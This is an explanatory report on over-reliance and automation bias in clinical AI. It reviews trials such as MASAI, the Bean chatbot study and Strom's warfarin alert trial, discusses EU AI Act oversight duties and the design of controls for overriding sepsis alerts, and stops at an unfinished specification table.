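Over-reliance can look trivial if a study measures it across all cases instead of only those where the AI was wrong. In a 2026 crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports harm from adopting the AI's errors in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this harm occurred in about 10% of the cases where it was possible. The 0.2% describes the product's effect in that trial, while the 10% is a better guide to what would happen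 if the AI made more errors.

### Members of the public who consult a chatbot

Patients have less knowledge to help them recognise bad advice, and they must also decide what to tell the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, chose among five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home.

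When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many users then left it out of their final answer. Leaving it out looks like under-reliance, but nobody can calculate a rate of under-reliance because the participants had not recorded a first answer. The choice was also hard, since the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of those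 were correct.

The chatbot needed to ask better questions to get the missing details, as a doctor does when taking a history. A display that made users more or less trusting would not have supplied those details. The chatbot also needed to be more consistent. Two users described a possible brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

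Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and give more consistent answers. Even so, the gap between the models' results alone and their results with users is a reason not to assume that a better model will help people by the same amount. The researchers also had a language model play the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people found difficult.

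### A favourable result in live breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI in a real mammography screening programme in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026) to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

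In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the AI's output while they read.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
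| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, so a rise would have suggested that radiologists were missing more cancers. The trial showed that the rate was no worse with AI, but not that it was better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the detection figures and the 6.7-point difference in sensitivity, and epocrates reports the sensitivity without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

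These results are compatible with Dratsch's. His team made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong after the initial ten. In a screening programme, however, more than 99% of women have no cancer, so a low score is nearly always correct. Even frequent over-reliance would affect few women in MASAI, while help with difficult cancers could benefit more women.

The AI also changed how the radiologists divided their attention. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a high score, so one could object if the other followed a wrong suggestion. A seeded-error experiment usually tests one person with no colleague to ask. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when mammograms are sorted this way, radiologists who know that a batch contains more cancers may unconsciously change how readily they call something suspicious.

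MASAI measured the outcome of the whole arrangement and did not record what radiologists thought before they saw the AI's output, so it gives no over-reliance rate. The risk of over-reliance would be greatest for cancers with low scores, which only one radiologist reads. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but to 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader and a reassuring score. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening. The MASAI results suggest that any over-reliance on low scores did not outweigh the benefits.

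### Explanations and heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Designers hope that a doctor will reject the model's conclusion about a chest X-ray if the coloured part is irrelevant.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions affected the accuracy of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure with the help of chest X-rays. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that these lowered accuracy by over 11 points, or by about nine points when explanations accompanied them. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by more than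 four points.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Citations were similarly associated with reliance in the CORA study, where doctors rated whether at least one source supported the system's answer.

| Doctor's decision | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
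|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors used the citations sensibly, since CORA was right more often when a source supported it. But this left them least protected when CORA was wrong and a source appeared to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so part of the association may exist because doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive were more likely to see support in its sources, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

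Explanations also take time to read, and the sepsis nurse has little. The most useful ones give her something she can check independently of the model. If the alert shows that the score depends mainly on a temperature of 39.4°C recorded three hours ago, she can take the temperature again. She can't check a statement that "vital sign patterns" contributed 62% to the score, though it may impress her more.

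### Asking for the user's judgement first

Users who commit to a judgement before they see the advice have an independent view to compare with it. Users who see the advice first may search only for evidence that agrees with it, or may not search at all, as the eye-tracking results suggest.

*AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which some doctors received the AI's opinion first and others received it second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial gives designers no strong reason to think that the order alone will prevent over-reliance.

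The CORA study also shows the limits of this approach, because every doctor in it recorded a first answer and they still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents also rated mammograms before seeing an AI assessment. They changed ratings for mixed reasons, and some had gone back to an area the AI had highlighted. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A before-and-after test should therefore record confidence too, because a doctor who keeps the same diagnosis but becomes more certain may cancel a useful follow-up test.

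A stricter version keeps the first judgement separate from the AI's. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement performed better than conventional double reading. However, the hospital still had to pay for two initial readings, whereas MASAI reduced the radiologists' work.

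Asking users for their own judgement before showing them the system's advice suits tasks they would perform anyway, such as reading a mammogram. It suits unsolicited alerts less well, because users can already infer the system's assessment from receiving an alert. The company could still show the doctor the readings and ask for an assessment before revealing the probability. At 20 seconds for each of the 189 alerts in the running example, this would take about an hour of staff time. To do the same for cases without an alert, doctors would have to assess the other 811 patients.

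### Steps that force reflection

People often follow a simple rule such as "the AI is usually right" instead of examining each recommendation. A designer can interrupt that habit with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes the user think before accepting advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs that delayed an AI's advice with ordinary designs that showed the recommendation and an explanation at once. In the online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a change that would reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One of the three designs showed the advice only on request, another asked for the participant's own answer first, and the third made the participant wait.

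The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary ones but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs were least helpful to the people a designer might most want to help. The participants were not clinicians and no patient's health was at stake, so it is unclear how a ward nurse would respond to the same steps on a night shift.

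Whether hospital staff dislike a step matters for safety, because they find ways around steps that slow them down. If a nurse had to type a reason before accepting or dismissing the sepsis alert, she might soon type "ok" every time. The company could require a reason only for the decision with the most serious consequences, such as starting antibiotics without a recorded examination. It should then measure whether the step helps nurses catch seeded errors.

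### Withholding or flagging uncertain advice

If a system's errors are concentrated among its least confident outputs, it can withhold those outputs and leave the decision to the user. Suppose that the 100 least confident outputs in the sepsis test include 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 40 of the 300 right ones. Withholding them would spare the doctors 60 wrong outputs at the loss of 40 right ones. If the remaining outputs helped and misled doctors at the same rates as in the test, the system's net benefit over no advice would rise from 32 extra correct answers to about 41.

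That estimate assumes that doctors would treat the remaining advice as they did before. But 87% of that advice would be right, up from 75%, so they might check it less. The improvement from withholding would disappear if the over-reliance rate rose from 40% to about 71%. Withholding also does not remove errors made with high confidence.

How a system tells users that it is withholding advice affects what they do. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this with people who classified wildlife photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Participants were more accurate when the system told them it was leaving the decision to them but did not show its uncertain prediction. The sepsis system should therefore show "no assessment: not enough data" instead of staying silent.

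Withholding low-confidence predictions can also discard useful advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that, in the lung pathology trial, the model's advice increased pathologists' accuracy at every level of model confidence. If pathologists benefit even from low-confidence predictions, hiding them would make diagnoses less accurate. A manufacturer should therefore compare users' accuracy with and without the advice at each confidence level before choosing a cut-off for hiding it.

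A milder option is to show uncertain advice with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 AI-trained doctors. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating from three other language models and a traffic light.

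Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging recent result for an interface change, and a traffic light takes little time to read. But the doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The overall score also does not indicate whether some doctors rejected correct advice because it had a poor rating.

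The result may be harder to repeat with a model's own mistakes, because researchers had inserted the errors. Other language models may be worse at spotting errors that arise naturally than errors a person has added, since models that learned from similar text can share the same misconception. The traffic light would then turn green beside a wrong answer. A manufacturer that wants to use this method should test it on errors its own product has made.

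### Training

Training aims to teach users when a system is likely to fail, so that they check its output more carefully in those cases. A manufacturer should not depend on it, because in the trial in Pakistan faulty advice lowered the doctors' scores even after 20 hours of instruction. For a hospital with 200 users, a course of that length would take 4,000 hours of staff time.

The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless. Untrained doctors might have lost more than 14 points. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to training and then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

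The content of training may matter more than its length. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, as users might in a sales demonstration or an induction session. The sepsis company could include false alerts and missed cases in its training and tell users after each one whether they caught the error. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch also recommends teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested neither measure, and accountability could encourage under-reliance if a hospital blames doctors more for following wrong advice than for rejecting right advice.

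### Is awareness of automation bias enough for the AI Act?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's awareness duty, Article 14(4)(b), is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only automation bias. They see a risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the instructions could satisfy. Because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers should have to show that their measures work.

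Laux and Ruschemeier object to how the EU AI Act divides responsibility. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, but over-reliance happens at the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A hospital, for example, decides how many patients each nurse has and who reads the alerts, and it affects how tired those people are. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this can plausibly be read as also requiring deployers to address automation bias as far as they control its causes.

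The experiments support their view that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with faulty advice. The radiology studies also support a role for deployers, because the least experienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions and a hospital chooses who reads the scans. The traffic-light trial weakens the contrast between awareness and design, because one of its two cues was only information about the model's accuracy. Information may therefore help if users receive it when they are deciding.

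Enforcement is also difficult, because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The same doctor might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony, supported by records such as the time users spent on each decision. Measuring automation bias directly requires a lot of data. In the CORA study, a doctor was right and the system wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions.

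They add that nobody can identify a biased decision without knowing the correct one, which is often disputed when an employer selects candidates for interview. The correct answer is easier to establish in medicine, where the sepsis company can use past cases with known diagnoses and add deliberate errors to a test before release. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" but doubt that European lawmakers would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. That objection is weaker for medical devices because their manufacturers often have to test the interface with users anyway, and recent trials have detected effects with between 44 and 72 doctors.

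Finally, Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the Act may push designers to overcorrect and build interfaces that lead users to reject correct advice. This concern is realistic, since under-reliance was already as common as over-reliance in the CORA results. They suspect that the Act reflects a preference for human error over machine error, but a patient whose true sepsis alert goes unanswered does not benefit from the error being human.

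They propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases against it. This would let the requirements change as evidence accumulates, but it would also make them hard for manufacturers to plan for, because researchers have not yet agreed on which countermeasures work. Until they do, an assessor could reasonably ask the sepsis company for both reliance rates, measured on its own interface with its intended users.

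## Designing the control that overrides a recommendation

A nurse who decides that a sepsis alert is wrong uses a control on the screen to override it. She may follow advice she does not believe if the control is awkward, but a very quick one lets her dismiss alerts without reading them. Much of the evidence on such controls comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Doctors override a warning by going ahead with the order. Most of these warnings use fixed rules, not AI, but they pose the same problem because many are irrelevant to the patient and a few prevent serious harm.

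### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override about four in five drug interaction warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint review of 44 studies, gives a pooled rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of several kinds of medication alert and gives override rates from 46% to 96%.

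A high override rate could reflect careless doctors or useless alerts. To find out which, some researchers have reviewed patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. The table compares two such studies, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
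|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting drugs, primary care | 60% | 68% of 496 sampled | about 19 |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 29% of 289 sampled | about 55 |

The last column is a rough calculation, because the researchers did not sample overrides evenly across prescribers. Even so, the override rates differ much less than the numbers of bad override decisions. Standards for judging overrides also vary. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

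Inappropriate overrides seem to be associated with more harm to patients. Poly and colleagues cite intensive-care data showing 16.5 drug-related injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. It is less clear whether the alerts themselves improve patients' health, because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

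More specific alerts can have much lower override rates. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the software warned doctors about a painkiller only if the patient's genes affected how the body processed it. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts. The rate differed widely between settings even for the same kind of alert, at 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

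### Alert fatigue and repeated alerts

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians stop responding properly to alerts because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers often infer it from a high override rate, which is a mistake if the overrides were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported inappropriate overrides. It proposes measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

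A fatigued clinician should dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians respond well to most alerts but wrongly dismiss one kind, they may be misjudging that danger, or the message may be badly designed. Making that alert fire less often would not help them and could suppress some true warnings.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used records from 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through, and the second is desensitisation, in which they get used to a particular alert over time. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier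 one for the same patient in the same year.

These figures support overload as the explanation. Desensitisation would predict a decline in acceptance of the six newly introduced reminders over time, but there was none. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. The sepsis company still has reason to remove repeated alerts before redesigning the alert's appearance.

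Response rates to sepsis alerts vary widely. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, and 38% of the evaluated alerts turned out to be sepsis. The two systems also differ in their data, their support from hospitals and what counts as a response, so better design can explain only part of the gap.

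### The default, editing and speed

The first design decision is what happens if nobody responds. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines software at a Shanghai hospital that lets a pharmacist check a doctor's reason for overriding a warning. If the pharmacist does not answer within 30 seconds, the prescription goes through. This keeps patients from waiting, but it treats silence as approval. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and the hospital issued 221 of those prescriptions.

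When nobody responds to a recommendation, the default should be the outcome that does the least harm. An unanswered sepsis alert should not start treatment, because three in four alerts are false, but it should not lapse either, because one in four is real. Passing it to a colleague avoids both problems. This could be needed often, since clinicians entered an evaluation within an hour for only 53% of TREWS alerts, though some may have examined the patient promptly and recorded it later.

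Users also need to be able to edit a recommendation when they agree with only part of it. Doctors had revised 86% of the 40,877 flagged prescriptions that the Shanghai hospital did not issue, so a choice between accepting and rejecting would have suited few of these cases. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes several depths of intervention. A user can reject a decision, modify it for the current case, or change the data, thresholds or rules behind it.

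Letting users change a system's settings is riskier than letting them correct its inputs. A nurse who notices that someone typed a temperature of 93°C should be able to correct it and see a new score. If she could raise the alert threshold for a patient whose blood pressure is always low, she would avoid some false alerts but might miss the warning when that patient became seriously ill. Herrmann recommends that interventions be temporary and that users be able to see clearly when the system has resumed its normal behaviour.

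It seems fair to make rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting it. If agreement takes one tap and disagreement takes a written paragraph, a tired user has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the patient. The argument against equal effort is that a little inconvenience prevents careless dismissals. The Shanghai system has three levels that differ in how hard they are to override.

| Level | What the doctor must do to keep the original prescription | Prescriptions not issued |
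|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Give a reason, which a pharmacist may check | 54% |
| Block | Not allowed | 97% |

The differences are large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. Doctors gave way on 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency and on under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis, so the content of the warning matters too. The table also does not show whether doctors were right to give way.

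The designer should match the effort each choice takes to the harm a wrong tap could cause. Dismissing a true sepsis alert without examining the patient could be fatal, so dismissing an alert at that stage can take an extra step. After the nurse has examined the patient, "sepsis suspected" and "sepsis not suspected" should take the same number of taps.

### Reasons, reversal and who is told

Requiring a reason for an override makes the user pause and gives the manufacturer information about faulty alerts. But the reasons users give are often uninformative. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common ones, such as "will monitor", revealed little about alert fatigue. In Shanghai, 97% of the flagged prescriptions with a documented reason were issued, so in practice giving a reason was usually enough to get a prescription issued.

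The reason a user gives for an override can also show that they followed the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times, and their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. Checking a reading before changing a patient's drugs is sensible, yet the software counted it as an override. The sepsis alert would have the same fault if it offered only "accept" and "dismiss", because neither option describes a nurse who examines the patient, as the alert recommends, and finds no sepsis.

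The company should ask for a reason only if the answer changes what happens next. "Already being treated for sepsis" can stop further alerts about that patient, whereas "clinical judgement" changes nothing. Clinicians resent giving reasons that have no effect. A doctor interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) complained that a pop-up kept returning even after staff had sent the pharmacy their reason for the override.

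A nurse can tap the wrong button or learn something new ten minutes later, so she should be able to reopen the alert and change her answer. The record should keep both answers, because otherwise staff could rewrite events after a patient came to harm. The software can cancel an antibiotic order when the answer changes, but it cannot undo the effects of a dose already given.

Postponing an alert is a weaker form of reversal that some doctors want. One doctor Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted to be able to minimise an alert and return to it later. Doctors chose "remind me next visit" for 15% of the blood pressure alerts, and did so more than once in a tenth of those cases. Such delays may be acceptable for blood pressure, but a postponed sepsis alert needs a deadline and another person to take over if the nurse misses it.

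Telling a second person about an override can catch mistakes. Pharmacists in Shanghai objected to about one in five of the prescriptions they decided on, and doctors accepted 160 of the 220 objections. But each notification interrupts whoever receives it, and staff may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. In the comments on the blood pressure alert, doctors often passed responsibility to another physician. The system should notify only people who need to act, and show everyone else the current status in the patient's record.

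### What the system does after an override

Repeating the same alert after an override is likely to annoy the user without telling her anything new. Silencing the alert permanently is dangerous, because a patient who did not have sepsis at 4 a.m. may have it by 6 a.m. Herrmann suggests that after a rejection, the system should resume when new information arrives or a deadline passes.

For the sepsis alert, this means not repeating it for a set period unless the patient gets worse, in which case the new alert should show what has changed. If each flagged patient triggered one alert, a nurse with eight patients would receive only one or two during their entire stays (8 × 18.9% ≈ 1.5). If the system repeated each alert every hour for 12 hours, she could receive about 18, most with no new information.

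The manufacturer may also want to use overrides to improve the algorithm. TREWS learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, and a list of well-founded dismissals could help any system avoid similar false alerts. But some dismissals will be mistakes. If nurses tend to miss sepsis in patients who have no fever, and the algorithm treats each dismissal as proof that the patient was well, it will learn to miss those patients too. The company should therefore train the algorithm on the patient's eventual diagnosis rather than on the nurse's dismissal.

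Herrmann argues that an organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that staff routinely have to override. Overrides should deal with exceptions, and even a well-designed control will not make up for an algorithm that is usually wrong about something important.

### A trial in which the alert blocked the order

In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a much stronger alert. It warned clinicians against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

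The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either the block or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist warned the prescriber. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Block | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Patients with delayed treatment | 4 | none reported |

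Clinicians in the first group gave up 111 orders, but would have given up only about 26 if they had responded like those in the second, so the block prevented or postponed about 85 more. But two patients waited for an antibiotic they needed and two waited for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. It had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from some patients would be unethical.

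The measure of success counted a response as desired if nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes, so it could not distinguish a dangerous order that a clinician abandoned from a necessary order that the block delayed. Ten minutes is also short. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts a prescription as an override if a doctor re-enters it within 48 hours, because many doctors apparently accept an alert and then reorder the drug. A manufacturer that tests a block should follow patients long enough to see both the initial response and any later reorder.

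The trial found one known delay in care for about every 21 additional orders the block stopped. Some of those orders might have led to serious bleeding, but a count of orders does not measure how many bleeds the block prevented. The result therefore does not show that the block did more good than harm, or that blocks are always wrong. The failure was in the procedure for exceptions, which was designed to be inconvenient and delayed care for patients who properly needed both drugs, such as certain people with HIV.

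### Choosing between a block, an interruption and a note

The trade-off in Strom's trial can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the share of flagged orders that really are wrong. Compared with a milder alert, suppose that a block stops an extra share *a* of the wrong orders and delays an extra share *b* of the necessary ones. The block does more good than harm if

*p* × *a* × harm from a wrong order > (1 − *p*) × *b* × harm from a delayed necessary order

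The numbers below are invented, with *a* at 40% and *b* at 30%.

| Wrong orders per 100 flagged | Extra wrong orders stopped | Extra necessary orders delayed | A block is justified if a delay does less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36 | 3 | 12 times the harm of a wrong order |
| 50 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 times the harm |
| 25 | 10 | 22.5 | 0.44 times the harm |

A block therefore needs a rule that is almost always right, delays that patients can tolerate, and a fast exception that a clinician can use at night. The drug combination in Strom's trial met the first condition better than most, but some patients could not safely wait. A dose a hundred times the maximum is a better candidate for a block, since hardly any patient needs it and the doctor can correct it in seconds.

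The sepsis alert involves no order that the system could block, so the nearest equivalent would be to lock the patient's record until the nurse responded. This could delay other treatment, and most of the locked records would belong to patients without sepsis.

An **interrupting alert** stops the user's work until she responds. It is justified if she needs to act soon, can act at that moment, and probably does not already know about the problem. The doctors whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed also thought that alerts should interrupt more when the danger is greater, and they would tolerate more false alerts for serious conditions. Only 22 people took part and most of those invited did not reply, so these views may not be typical.

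Khan and Schnipper cite a health system in which 53,106 interrupting alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. That is long enough to close a window but not to review a patient. The lost time matters less than the effect on how users respond to other alerts, which these figures don't measure.

The sepsis alert meets the conditions for interrupting the ward nurse, because she can reach the bedside within minutes and, on average, one in four patients she examines after an alert will have sepsis. It does not meet them for the on-call doctor, who cannot examine the patient from another floor, so he should hear about the alert only when the nurse has findings to report.

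A **passive note** stays in the record until someone looks for it. It suits information that is useful but not urgent, or that the team already has. The sepsis alert should become a note once doctors have started treating the patient for sepsis. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians dismissed Epic's alert because the patient was already being treated for sepsis, or because they were not on the patient's main team. A note is not enough for a new warning about a life-threatening condition, because the nurse may not open the record for hours.

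### When an override works on screen but fails on the ward

A manufacturer can add a button to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to disregard or reverse an output, but whether people can use it in practice also depends on the hospital. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The law firm warns that a workflow may give reviewers limited time, information and practical authority, and may treat a supposed recommendation as the default decision.

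Time is the simplest obstacle. A hospital doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal, and said that an alert about something else was not a priority at that moment. Time pressure makes staff more likely to dismiss a pop-up, but also more likely to accept a recommendation that goes ahead unless someone writes an objection.

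Missing information further reduces the time users have to decide whether to override. Users of Epic's sepsis alert could not review the patient's record without leaving the alert window. They wanted to make their own assessment first, so an override button there prompted them to decide before they had the evidence.

Liability can make following an alert safer for the clinician even when it is worse for the patient. Suppose a hospital records the name and time whenever someone dismisses an alert, but keeps no comparable record when someone follows a false one. A nurse who dismisses a true alert leaves a clear record of her mistake, while a doctor who gives unnecessary antibiotics can point to the hospital's procedure. Staff who understand this may follow alerts they doubt. The remedy is to record followed and dismissed alerts in the same detail, and to investigate unnecessary treatment as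 seriously as missed sepsis.

The people who choose the alerts face pressure too. A member of one committee that Khan and Schnipper studied said colleagues feared that, without an interrupting alert, staff would miss something and an accreditor would cite the hospital. Those colleagues can see the risk of having too few alerts, but nobody records the attention lost to an extra one. One information systems specialist considered an alert really good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

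Performance targets can discourage users from overriding a recommendation. If a hospital rewards its wards for accepting 90% of sepsis alerts, nurses are pushed to agree with the system even though only a quarter of its alerts are correct. A target for examining patients on time is safer because it lets nurses decide whether the alert is correct.

### The nH Predict case

The dispute over nH Predict concerns this sort of pressure, although the tool supports insurance decisions, not diagnoses. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. NaviHealth, then part of UnitedHealth Group, used it when managing care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people.

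In November 2023, the estates of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to end payment for care that patients still needed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

That same month, the health news outlet STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, according to STAT.

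UnitedHealth denies the central claim, saying that the tool serves as a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

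The 90% figure is weaker evidence about the tool than it appears. If 0.2% of patients appealed, 200 of every 100,000 denials went to appeal and 180 were reversed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is not an error rate for the other 99,800 denials. The figure also measures the company's decisions, which may have differed from the tool's predictions.

The reported 1% target bears more directly on overrides. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not have approved even one extra day without missing it. If it applied to an average, she would have had to offset that day with shorter stays for other patients. Either way, she could have been fully permitted to override the on-screen prediction and still had a good reason not to. If staff decided on Medicare's criteria alone, as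 UnitedHealth says, its records should show many stays that differed substantially from the predictions.

### An override specification for the sepsis alert

This invented specification builds on the earlier risk analysis. The alert reads: "Examine the patient in bed 12 for sepsis by 04:15. Of 100 patients with this alert, about 25 develop sepsis." The readings it is based on appear underneath, and the nurse can open the full record without closing the alert.

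| Design choice | Specification |
|---|---|
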